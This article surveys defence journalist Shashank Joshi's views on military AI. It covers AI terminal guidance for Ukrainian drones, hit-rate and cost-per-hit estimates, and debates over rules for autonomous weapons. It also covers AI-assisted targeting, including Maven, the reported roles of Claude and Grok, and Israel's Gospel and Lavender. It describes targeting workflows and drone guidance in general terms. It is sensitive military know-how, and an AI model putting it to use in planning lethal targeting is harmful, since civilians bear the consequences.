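# Shashank Joshi on AI targeting, drones and the automation of war

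## Who Shashank Joshi is and how he approaches military AI

Shashank Joshi is a British journalist and defence analyst. He was defence editor of The Economist from 2018 to 2026 and is now its Washington bureau chief. His time as defence editor spanned Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the war in Gaza and the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026. In these wars, armed forces used artificial intelligence to steer small drones onto their targets, help staffs draw up lists of things to bomb and combine scattered intelligence into one picture for commanders. Joshi has written and spoken about these uses for both general audiences and soldiers.

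### Career and outlets

Joshi was a researcher before he became a journalist. After Cambridge he went to Harvard as a Kennedy Scholar, then worked at Oxford University's Changing Character of War Programme and at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think-tank in London. He has published books on Iran's nuclear programme and on India's armed forces. *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist* (Roush, 2026) reported his new post on April 23rd 2026. His successor as defence editor is Alex Turner, who spent more than 25 years in the British Army, first in the infantry and later in senior jobs at the Ministry of Defence. Turner was due to start in September 2026 (Roush, 2026, *The Economist hires Turner as defense editor*).

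Joshi made his main statements on military AI before he moved to Washington. The latest date from March 2026, a few weeks into the Iran war, so they reflect his early view of that war as a defence editor and don't show what he has concluded since.

His longest written work on the subject is in special reports, the multi-chapter supplements that The Economist publishes on a single theme. The Economist named him in an email to subscribers as the author of seven chapters on the future of war, with reporting from command posts in Kyiv, NATO headquarters in Brussels and exercises in the English countryside. RUSI's profile, *Shashank Joshi*, lists further special reports on military technology and on espionage. From 2023 to 2026 he wrote the War Room, a weekly newsletter with more than 120,000 subscribers. He also presents Inside Defence, a monthly video podcast whose guests have included the head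 of NATO and a chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

In February 2025 the French defence ministry invited Joshi to give the keynote on AI and war at the École Militaire in Paris, during the international AI Action Summit. The ministry's programme, *AI Action Summit*, lists him for half an hour under the heading "AI on the Battlefield Today", straight after the opening speech and just before Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance's forces.

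Joshi shares much of his thinking on AI in conversation, and he has been a repeated guest on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast. He gives the fullest account of his general approach in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, from February 2025, where he talks with Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had recently left a Pentagon post overseeing emerging military capabilities.

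### Which views are his

Most articles in The Economist carry no byline, and its leaders (editorials) state the newspaper's position. An Economist article about AI and war is therefore weak evidence of what Joshi believes, even if it appeared while he ran the defence coverage. A colleague or several people may have written it. A view counts as his only if the newspaper names him as the author, he says it in his own voice, or an interviewer credits the piece to him and he accepts the credit.

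An unsigned Economist article from March 2026, "How America and Israel built vast military targeting machines", shows how this works in practice. The show notes for *How AI is really being used in war*, an Economist podcast episode with Joshi as a guest, link to the article and to a briefing and a leader on AI from 2024, without naming an author for any of them. But in ChinaTalk's *Iran*, published the same month as the article, Schneider introduces it as Joshi's, and Joshi explains what he was trying to do in it. This is enough to treat the article as his work. The 2024 leader remains the newspaper's opinion, though it may be close to his.

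Even a piece credited to Joshi may include other people's reporting. Discussing the targeting article, he attributes a point about Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon to his colleague Anshel Pfeffer, and RUSI's count of more than 30 cover stories includes some that he co-wrote. Interviews are the clearest guide to his own judgement, but the wording is looser than in print, the transcripts are often trimmed, and on a podcast with four speakers it is easy to mistake one guest's remark for another's.

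### What he thinks his job is

"I see my job as not giving people the answers," Joshi told ChinaTalk. He wants readers to overhear the argument that well-informed people are having and to know what each side would say. He also tries to get them to read things they would otherwise skip, which he compares to making them eat their vegetables. He might include an academic essay by Horowitz in a piece about the future of drones, or spend a page on defence budgets. His editors may not welcome that page, but Horowitz has persuaded him that nobody can understand military innovation without understanding budgets.

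He does not always hold back in this way. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the first half of the February 2025 interview, he describes a row on Twitter with J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, set off by posts that Joshi himself calls intemperate. Vance argued that Russia had more men and firepower and would win whatever America did. Joshi answered that such advantages do not always produce a decisive victory, that Russia's lead in artillery had narrowed, and that it was losing 1,200 to 1,300 men a day, killed and wounded. A year later, two weeks into the Iran war, Schneider asked him how the campaign was going strategically, and he said "terribly". His description of the job fits his articles better than his interviews, which contain most of his own verdicts.

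Horowitz says that Joshi's column may be the only outside writing on defence that many senior people in the Pentagon read in a week. He also says that senior officials have very little time to read and that much of what reaches them passes through their staffs first. Horowitz is a sympathetic source, since Joshi quotes him and has helped to popularise his ideas. Joshi says officials tell him that they cannot take a classified computer on a plane but can take The Economist. A specialist in armoured warfare also told him that a general had noticed the specialist's arguments only after Joshi quoted them. These anecdotes are decent evidence that officials read Joshi, but neither man points to a decision that changed as a result.

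Joshi gets information from the defence establishment and also teaches its officers. He is a distinguished fellow of RUSI and lectures regularly at the UK Defence Academy, including on its Higher Command and Staff Course for senior officers. An older University of Oxford biography also lists lectures at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. He has disclosed such ties. When he quoted a speech that the head of Britain's armed forces had given at RUSI, he mentioned his seat on its advisory board. His use of unnamed sources is harder to allow for. His account of how American targeting software works, for example, rests partly on conversations with people on the military and AI sides whom he does not identify. They know things that no outsider does, but they may also want their systems to look good, and readers cannot check what they say.

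Joshi discounts some of what his sources tell him. When he cited General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, on the share of casualties that drones cause, he reminded ChinaTalk listeners that the general now lives in London, far from the front, and should be taken with a pinch of salt. In Mounk's *Shashank Joshi on How Warfare is Changing*, he repeated a Ukrainian deputy minister's figure of 10m drones a year but immediately added that it may be exaggerated. He said that even half or a third of that number would still be mass production.

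### Insight, autonomy and decision support

Horowitz calls AI a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to any single weapon. That makes it awkward to discuss as one thing. Joshi grants that there are a million ways to divide it up, but he sorts its military uses under three headings.

Insight is the analysis of intelligence. Software that searches satellite photographs for Russian tanks is his example.

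Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as steering to a target, with little or no human supervision. Joshi's main example comes from Ukraine, where both armies rely on electronic warfare to jam or fake the radio and navigation signals that drones and other weapons depend on. A drone that loses its radio link as it approaches a target will usually miss. If its onboard software can recognise the target in the camera image, the drone can fly the last stretch on its own, even when the link is jammed. Engineers call this terminal guidance.

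He uses "decision support" to mean software that gathers information, proposes options and helps coordinate forces, while people formally decide. His example is the help that American headquarters, including European Command and the 18th Airborne Corps, gave Ukraine over the first three years of the war. The help involved combining Russian phone records, intercepted radio signals, satellite photographs and radar images into one picture, so that commanders could act faster than their opponents.

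Joshi thinks decision support is the use of AI most likely to transform war, if any does, although he concedes that it is hard to define and that few people outside the armed forces understand it. He gives his reasons only briefly. Decision support bears on command and control, which means directing and synchronising everything a force does, and it applies at every level, from a company or battalion linking its sensors to its guns up to a headquarters running a whole theatre. Better software for reading images improves only that task, and a better guidance chip improves only one type of weapon, but a headquarters that gets from sighting to order more quickly gets more out of every sensor and weapon it already has. Joshi was describing decision support's potential, and did not claim in 2025 that the transformation had already happened.

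The headings overlap. The same object-recognition technique can find a tank in a satellite photograph, keep a drone on course towards it, or add it to a list for a commander. American forces and NATO use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built largely by Palantir, for targeting and command. Joshi describes intelligence analysis as one of its several components. One way to tell the headings apart is by who acts on the output, which is an analyst for insight, the machine itself for autonomy, and a commander or staff officer for decision support.

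Schneider raised a more basic objection to Joshi's scheme. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects far more capable systems and might regard the scheme as "weak sauce". Horowitz suggested that an AI equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins might find materials that hide aircraft from radar, batteries that make energy weapons practical, or new ways of detecting submarines. Joshi's three headings of insight, autonomy and decision support don't include such discoveries, because they cover what armed forces do with AI and not what AI might invent for them. Horowitz added that nobody can tell in advance which breakthroughs will come when, and that governments are often slow to adopt what companies invent quickly. Joshi did not answer the objection directly. His scheme suits the wars already under way that he reports on, but it is less useful for forecasting.

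He also insists that all three are limited by how many sensors and weapons a force has. He likes to quote a 2023 warning from the British Army Review that an enemy might field more formations than the army's sensors or long-range weapons could handle. A force with superb software for finding moving soldiers does not deter anyone if it lacks the ammunition to hit them week after week.

### The vocabulary of the cases

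Horowitz complains that people use "drone" for cruise missiles, surveillance aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Joshi replied that his editors would sack him if he wrote in the proper acronyms. The most important type in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. Joshi explained to ChinaTalk that drones form a swarm only if they communicate and coordinate, however many are in the air. He pointed out that Brimstone, a British missile about two decades old, can already do a version of this, because when one missile picks a tank, the next picks another.

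The basic term in targeting is the target bank, a stored list of possible targets, often already matched with suitable weapons. Militaries fill it through surveillance, which Joshi considers wider and sharper than ever, though it still leaves gaps. He told ChinaTalk that American forces had destroyed Iran's dedicated minelaying craft by March 2026, but that Iran could still lay mines from fishing boats in a crowded strait because the aircraft and satellites that might have spotted them were being used elsewhere.

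Precise mass is Horowitz's name for accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. He argues that precision grew more expensive for about 40 years, but that cheaper electronics, better software and easier manufacturing have now reversed the trend. Joshi restates the idea as more capability per dollar, and leaves open whether it amounts to a revolution. In his interview with Mounk, he described object recognition running on a $50 chip, and said that middling powers and armed groups could now obtain precision once reserved for the CIA or some other agency with billions to spend.

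A high-low mix is a force that combines a few expensive, capable weapons with many cheap ones. The two kinds can work together, as when a salvo of cheap drones uses up the enemy's air defences and gives a costly cruise missile an easier path through. Joshi says this interaction is the hardest thing he has to explain to ordinary readers. He also says he does not know what the right mix is, or how anyone would find out. Horowitz answered that it probably differs between countries, and even between wars for the same country.

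## AI-guided drones in Ukraine and the limits of autonomous weapons

Joshi's views on autonomy start from the practical problem that pilots on the Ukrainian front often lose contact with their drones just before impact.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

An FPV drone sends video to its pilot, who sends back steering commands, and a jammer blocks one signal or the other with noise. Armies place jammers close to what they want to protect, so the link often fails in the last few seconds, when the pilot has the least room to correct. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, describes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025 and came away "a bit disillusioned". Jamming was one of his complaints.

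Horowitz told ChinaTalk that an army can update its radio software, harden its drones at extra cost, or change its tactics to fool the local jammers. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. With terminal guidance, a drone needs no link to its operator for the last stretch of its flight.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of an AI-guided drone in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot flew it by hand and picked a target on his screen, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick, and a small onboard computer kept correcting the course until the drone reached the car. The drone's maker, The Fourth Law, trained a neural network on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles.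 A person still chooses the target, and the software steers the drone for roughly the last 500 metres.

Jammers also affect long-range drones by blocking or faking satellite navigation signals. Ukraine's defence ministry says some of its drones now work out where they are by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). The drones switch to automatic control for the final approach to the target.

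Joshi had already set out this reasoning in *Restraining the robots* (2019), an unsigned Economist briefing. A Brussels university's media records credit it to him under the title *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* (Joshi, 2019). He wrote that an enemy's ability to cut the link between weapon and operator is an argument for more autonomy, but added that the enemy would then try to fool the weapon's sensors.

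Jamming may also explain why drone swarms have been slow to appear, which Joshi says his readers often ask about. Horowitz suggested that one person might oversee 50 drones that each steer themselves over the last two kilometres. Commanders might not want those drones to communicate with each other, because the enemy could jam or hack the signals.

### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

In February 2025, Joshi told ChinaTalk that highly trained drone pilots in elite units hit their targets up to 70-75% of the time, while an average pilot managed perhaps 15-20%. With AI guidance over the last few hundred metres, and in some cases the last two kilometres, he said pilots with about 30 minutes of training hit more than 80% of the time. He got the manual figures from Ukrainian FPV operators and attributed the AI-guided figure to the companies and other bodies building the systems, which have an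 interest in reporting a high number.

The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its chance of hitting. An average pilot, with a hit rate of 15-20%, uses five to nearly seven drones per hit, while guided drones, at 80%, average 1.25. A guided drone can therefore cost between four times (80 ÷ 20) and 5.3 times (80 ÷ 15) as much as a plain one and still match an average pilot's cost per hit. To match an elite pilot's, it can cost only 7-14% more.

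In Bateman and Feldstein (2026), *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, Steve Feldstein, a technology and warfare specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, puts the price of a plain FPV at about $400 and one with a good guidance system at about $1,000. He says cheaper systems, at around $100, "don't work very well". The table combines his prices with Joshi's rates and two less favourable ones. The first is a manual rate of 30-50%, which an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The second is a guided rate of 60%, which Feldstein mentions as a possibility, not a measurement.

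| Drone and pilot | Price | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, average pilot | $400 | 15-20% | 5-6.7 | $2,000-2,670 |
| Plain, official's 2024 rate | $400 | 30-50% | 2-3.3 | $800-1,330 |
| Plain, elite pilot | $400 | 70-75% | 1.3-1.4 | $530-570 |
| Guided, developers' rate | $1,000 | 80% | 1.25 | $1,250 |
| Guided, lower rate | $1,000 | 60% | 1.7 | $1,670 |

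By Joshi's figures, guidance roughly halves an average pilot's cost per hit but would double an elite pilot's. If ordinary pilots really hit 30-50% of the time, most of the saving disappears. This helps explain why Joshi said guidance "changes the economics" while Feldstein judged that in many cases the economics were not yet good enough. But if the $50 chip that Joshi described to Mounk were the only extra expense and the hit rate were still 80%, a hit would cost about $560, much the same as with an elite pilot without guidance.

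Joshi did not say whether the developers' success rate covers every drone launched or only those whose software locked on to a target. A rate measured from lock-on leaves out drones that crash or lose their link earlier. If a quarter of drones never reached lock-on, an 80% rate after lock-on would be 60% per launch.

Joshi also spoke of the cost per kill, which is a different quantity because a hit may only damage a vehicle. An experienced pilot may also choose a weak spot that the software does not aim for. The ratios above apply to kills only if a guided hit does as much damage as a manual one.

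Guidance could be worth having even where it saves nothing on drones, if half an hour's training gets a recruit close to an elite pilot's results. Elite pilots are scarce and take a long time to train, so an army cannot simply buy more of them at the cost per hit in the table. Joshi was thinking of Europe's shrunken armies, which have few reserves and would have to replace their losses quickly after the first round of a war.

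### How far guidance has spread

In early 2026 the technology still looked marginal. Feldstein said that about 10,000 of some 2.4m drones in use the year before, or 0.4%, had any AI on board, and that the share was rising. He compared the 2.4m with an expected Ukrainian output of 4.5m in the year he was speaking, so the figure probably describes 2024.

Reports from later in 2026 describe much wider use. Axe writes that short-range FPVs began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and that fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026. From that spring, he says, the larger drones hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. He considers the jamming problem largely solved and thinks the middle-strike drones may be decisive. By October, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's guided FPV, according to NPR.

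Air defence has adopted AI more slowly. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's long-range Shahed-type attack drones since November. That is still a small number for seven months, because Russia launches Shaheds night after night.

Soldiers disagree about how well the guidance works. A drone operator named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press, in an undated report, that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against a vehicle crossing uneven ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, said in the same report that Russia's fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective. These judgements may predate the latest systems. Wider adoption suggests that units now find guidance useful, but it doesn't confirm an 80% hit rate. The makers' claims should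 be treated with caution, including the statement by the head of The Fourth Law to NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective".

Russia is developing similar drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. Horowitz had warned a few months earlier that Russia could give its Shaheds similar guidance. Any lead Ukraine has in software may therefore be short.

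### Tactical transparency and the ground war

Joshi discussed the drones in a wider context in May 2026 in "Easier to start, harder to win", his farewell essay as defence editor of The Economist. The essay also circulates as *Wars are hard to win* (2026). The Economist credits it to "our defence editor", and Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) names Joshi as the author. He wrote the essay two months after his interviews on the Iran war, and the half about bombing Iran belongs with the debate over AI-assisted targeting.

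The essay's main idea is tactical transparency, the partial ability to see and strike what moves on a battlefield. Joshi traces it to more and better sensors, precise weapons, and networks that carry usable information from one to the other. In an earlier special report, *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield*, he recalled that Soviet generals in the 1970s worried about America's lead in all three and called the combination the "reconnaissance-strike complex". More people can now afford it. Joshi stresses that transparency is patchy and that an enemy can always contest it.

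Drones have created a belt of ground in eastern Ukraine where almost any movement is dangerous. Joshi says the belt was once 5km deep and is now often closer to 30km. In February 2026 Ukrainian soldiers trying to join comrades in the town of Myrnohrad could not use vehicles and had to creep through the forests, which could take weeks. Both sides now send food and water by drone. Ukrainian forces used uncrewed ground vehicles on more than 24,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, including some to evacuate the wounded.

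Joshi nevertheless warns against crediting drones with all this. A drone combines sensor and weapon under one operator, so it is easy to forget what else a successful attack needs. In his account the belt also depends on artillery, fortifications, satellite communications and a huge amount of pilot training. He thinks soldiers have made this mistake before, crediting a weapon with what its best-organised users achieved. The Turkish-made TB2 drone became famous for helping to stop the Russian tanks heading for Kyiv in 2022, but artillery mattered more, and Russian electronic warfare soon made the TB2 less effective.

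His warning also applies to the statistics. Wells and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *The Q&A*, put small drones' share of battlefield casualties at 75%. That figure classifies casualties by what struck them, without measuring how far mines, shelling or another drone's camera had already exposed them. Similarly, a hit rate for terminal guidance covers only the last stage of an attack, after somebody has found the target and flown the drone close to it.

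The essay's experts disagree about how long the deadlock will last. General Zaluzhny thinks large-scale manoeuvre, in which armies advance with speed and shock, is now "unattainable" and will return only when robots fight robots at machine speed. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, says the scale of the sensor revolution is "easy to exaggerate", and that lasers, jammers and devices that blind satellites may tilt the balance back. The hit rate of America's GPS-guided Excalibur shells fell from 70% to 6% within months as Russia learned to jam them, which gives his view some support and suggests that the 80% rate for guided drones may not last. But attackers adapt too, as they have with fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance, and countermeasures against one generation of drone may not work on the next.

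William Owen, who edits Military Strategy Magazine and advises the British army, blames the armies more than the technology. He argues that $3,000 FPVs would be "mostly, if not completely, irrelevant" against Israeli equipment and training. That claim has not been tested, and the evidence is mixed. In Lebanon Israel controlled the air but still had to clear villages on foot, and Hizbullah has recently used fibre-optic drones to inflict casualties. Israel responded by pushing deeper, which suggests that drones had not pinned its army down as they have the armies in Ukraine. NATO forces did badly in exercises that Ukrainian drone operators helped to run as a test. "We failed and failed dramatically," a Swedish official said of one. Owen could be right about well-prepared armies but too confident that Western armies are well prepared.

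Rob Lee, a specialist on the war, agrees with Zaluzhny that defenders have the advantage at present, but he thinks armies can create "pockets of superiority" without waiting for robots. Ukraine might spend weeks locating Russian drone teams in one sector, then blind them, shell them and attack them with its own drones, so that armour could rush five or ten kilometres beyond the front line. His model is 1918, when surprise, accurate artillery and small assault teams ended the trench deadlock. Lee expected successful armoured advances of this kind in 2026. Joshi seems drawn to this view, since he asks what Ukraine should push through such gaps if not tanks.

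The best evidence that armour still has some use comes from two "turtle tanks", which their crews had heavily modified against drones. Lee says that in 2025 Ukraine's 20th mechanised brigade needed more than 60 FPVs to stop the pair, and that one would have got through if its gearbox had not failed. At a hit rate of 15-20%, 60 launches would produce 9-12 hits, compared with 48 at 80%. Joshi doesn't report how many drones hit, so we can't tell whether guidance would have helped or whether the armour absorbed the blows. Sixty drones cost $24,000 at Feldstein's price and $180,000 at Owen's, so they may still have cost less than the tanks, but the defenders had difficulty launching enough of them in time.

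### Open and cluttered battlefields

Joshi is enthusiastic about terminal guidance, but not about autonomy in every setting. He told ChinaTalk that the front in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, is in some ways uncluttered, because anything that moves there is likely to be a Russian military vehicle and a drone won't hit a school bus by mistake. He thinks the same would hold for software picking out ships during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He worries much more about fighting in Tallinn or Taipei, or in places like Gaza and Beirut, where civilians, buildings and tunnels are packed together. He doubts that autonomy will be good enough for such places soon.

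Horowitz agreed. He said the limit is the quality of the technology and that, even leaving ethics aside, cities are the last place autonomous weapons would appear. It is far easier to tell whether something is an enemy ship or aircraft than to identify a target in a city.

Both men may make the open cases sound too easy. Ukrainian vehicles also move along the front, as do robots evacuating the wounded. Even in an empty field, it can be hard to tell whether a soldier is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. In his essay Joshi describes a video of a Russian soldier who gestures to a drone to kill his comrade instead, before it kills them both. Joshi notes that neither soldier was clearly out of the fight in the legal sense. Straits are not always clear of civilians either. Horowitz assumed that fishing boats would leave the Taiwan Strait if war came, but in March 2026 Joshi pointed to the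 danger of Iran laying mines from fishing boats in crowded waters.

Joshi said the Royal Air Force did not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. He allowed that this might be "ultra conservative", but governments have to decide now what to build for that date. Horowitz bet that armed forces were underestimating how fast AI would improve, but thought they might be right about how long it takes to design, fund and build an aircraft. The software could therefore be ready well before 2040, but without an aircraft to use it in. Joshi had identified another possible bias in 2019, when he wrote that air forces have an interest in keeping jobs for pilots.

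### Rules for autonomous weapons

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, and this is still how drones are usually used in Ukraine. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, said in May 2026 that there were many claims of experiments but no fully autonomous drones on the battlefield yet. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

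Such statements depend on what "fully autonomous" means. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz complained that nobody knows. Joshi had the same difficulty in his 2019 briefing. Switzerland's definition covered any weapon that partly replaces a human in the use of force, including some already in service. Britain's covered only machines able to understand "higher level intent and direction", none of which existed. Joshi's main example was the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that can hunt for radars unsupervised or fly under remote control, depending on its software.

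For that reason, Joshi wrote that agreements to limit autonomous weapons "might be desirable" but would be very difficult to enforce. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but an autonomous drone may look identical to one without autonomy because the only difference is a few lines of code. He also expected countries fighting for survival to drop legal and ethical restraints if autonomy gave them an advantage. Joshi has taken no clear position for or against a treaty, and his 2026 essay discusses the erosion of the laws of war without proposing new rules for autonomous weapons.

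Joshi's newspaper, The Economist, took a more definite position in *How to tame autonomous weapons*, an unsigned leader published alongside the briefing. It backed a Franco-German proposal for a code of conduct and more openness about new weapons, instead of a ban. It said humans should stay "on the loop", able to watch a weapon and step in, when the weapon roams widely or for long periods. If jamming cut the link, the weapon should hold fire or return.

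Ukraine has since adopted guidance so that drones can strike after the link fails. The leader's concern may not cover an FPV flying its last 500 metres to a car that a pilot has just selected, since the drone doesn't roam far or choose its own target. The rule would matter more for drones that fly 150 miles behind the front, particularly if software began to pick their targets. Feldstein would start with such long- and medium-range weapons, and have the major militaries agree on basic limits before anyone tries to regulate millions of small quadcopters. His approach would narrow the problem, but inspectors would still have to find out what the software does.

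Governments have moved slowly by comparison. States began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms about five years before Joshi's briefing, but by May 2026 they had not started negotiating a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes them as still setting out their concerns and preparing for a possible text, ahead of a UN vote on whether to continue the discussions, open treaty negotiations or abandon the effort.

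## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine a pilot usually picks the target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. American and Israeli forces also use AI at an earlier stage, to help staff decide what to bomb. Joshi's main account of this is his March 2026 article on the two countries' "targeting machines", which has also appeared as The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. He discussed it on ChinaTalk the same month. In May he returned to the bombing of Iran in his farewell essay for The Economist.

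### From intelligence to air strike

Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters in Tampa, Florida, that runs American operations in the Middle East, chooses the targets for American strikes in Iran. A commander there draws up options for different scenarios, such as bombing nuclear sites or toppling the regime. The intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. It includes "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and similar places.

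A "weaponeer" then matches each target with a munition, such as a bunker-buster for a buried site or a GPS-guided bomb for a building. Software simulates how blast, heat and fragments would spread to estimate the chance of destroying the target and the likely harm to civilians. Lawyers review the targets, but a former American commander told The Economist that they only explain the consequences of a strike and leave the decision to the commander. Planners combine everything into a war plan, which the operations staff turn into orders for aircraft, typically two days ahead. After the strike, analysts assess the damage.

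Maven began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone footage for possible militant hideouts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It now supports most of the targeting process. Joshi gives the example of an Iranian who mentions in a Telegram message that a missile-launcher has just driven past the house. Maven can match that message with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios, propose a target, suggest a weapon and later help assess the damage.

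AI has mainly changed the speed of targeting and the number of people it requires. A former NATO general told Joshi that Maven could do in two minutes what once took dozens of people tens of hours. A European general said his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped for 3,000. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, cited a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Most of these figures come from people who built or used the system, and they all measure output rather than how often the targets were wrong.

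### What Claude did

Much of the public debate was about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Joshi told ChinaTalk that Claude was "not actually doing all that much" and that reports of it identifying targets were misleading. He said that purpose-built models recognise objects and that Claude mainly coordinates the other models. His sources were unnamed insiders.

Other reporters' sources described a larger role for Claude. A Washington Post report, reprinted by The News, described Claude as embedded in a system that was helping to prioritise targets in real time. According to Responsible Statecraft, Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to Maven. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) lists Claude among the tools that generate targets, rank them and help pair them with weapons.

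These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. A model that never examines a satellite image could still take an officer's request, pass it to other software and turn the results into a ranked list. Joshi might call that coordination and the Post's sources targeting. But if Claude does rank targets, it affects what a commander looks at first, and Joshi's description understates its role.

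In June 2026 the American government disclosed that Maven also uses Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It did so while asking a court to dismiss a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. According to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, declared that a government version of Grok supported missions "including targeting". Stanley also said under oath that Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to L'Orient Today. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* noted that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

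The disclosure supports Joshi on one point, since Maven evidently does not depend on Claude alone. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps was already planning in March to use Maven without Claude. But Stanley's statement confirms that the Pentagon uses general-purpose models for targeting, although the government had a legal motive to stress how much it needed Grok.

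Joshi's essay in May makes models such as Claude sound more important than he had suggested in March. He cites Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, for estimates that the system could produce 5,000 targets a day when combined with such models, more than 12 times the 400 a day he gives for the Iran campaign. The higher figure is for what the system might do, so his March account of Claude's role could still be right. Anthropic cannot say whether it is, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the armed forces had used its models.

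### Israel's target banks, Gospel and Lavender

Israel's targeting system grew out of the Yom Kippur war of 1973, when Soviet-made air defences inflicted heavy losses on its aircraft. The air force began collecting and combining data on enemy missile batteries, which helped it win a decisive victory over Syria in 1982. In 2006 Israel fought Hizbullah in Lebanon for 34 days, and its generals complained that they had run out of targets. Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, extended the method from missile batteries to every kind of target. Israel's chief of staff eventually had a bound book of Hamas targets and could pick one within minutes of a rocket launch from Gaza.

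By 2026 Israel no longer had a shortage of targets. Its planners astonished the Americans by arriving with thousands of Iranian targets, including leaders' homes, bases, missile factories and civilian infrastructure. Each was already matched with munitions.

Two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, became known during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described them in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, citing current and former Israeli intelligence officers. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates how likely individuals are to be militants. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a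 junior militant.

The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, and Responsible Statecraft repeats the figure. If that rate applied to the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked some 3,700 people.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes an army statement calling such systems "merely tools". Both sides agree that people approved the targets, but they disagree about whether that approval was a real check. A written rule requiring it is not evidence of how officers behaved under pressure.

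Joshi's article names neither system, so it is not his verdict on the +972 allegations. On the wider issue, the European general he interviewed said that Israel had given its software more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have been allowed. An Israeli source told him that AI helps a careful intelligence officer reduce collateral damage but will also find more targets for one who "cares less about who gets hurt". An accurate system can therefore still cause a lot of harm if its users set loose limits.

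### Harm per strike and total harm

Joshi writes that modern American and Israeli systems are far better than their predecessors at finding targets and "at minimising civilian casualties per strike". This is plausible, because software can simulate a blast before anyone drops a bomb, and an officer told him that the tools tend to spot civilian objects better than a harried analyst. But he gives no casualty rates for the old and new systems.

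Even if the claim is true, it is not enough to estimate how many civilians die in a war. Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. If harm per strike halves while strikes rise tenfold, total harm rises fivefold. Harm per strike would have to fall by 90% to offset the increase in strikes.

The available numbers for Iran can't settle the question. HRANA, a human-rights monitor, had counted almost 1,800 deaths, mostly of civilians, when the article appeared. American forces had hit about 6,000 targets by March 12th and Israel had hit many others, which suggests fewer than 0.3 recorded deaths per target. That may be low by historical standards, but a fair comparison would need figures from earlier wars that count deaths and targets the same way. One strike on a school also accounted for almost a tenth of the recorded deaths, which the average doesn't show.

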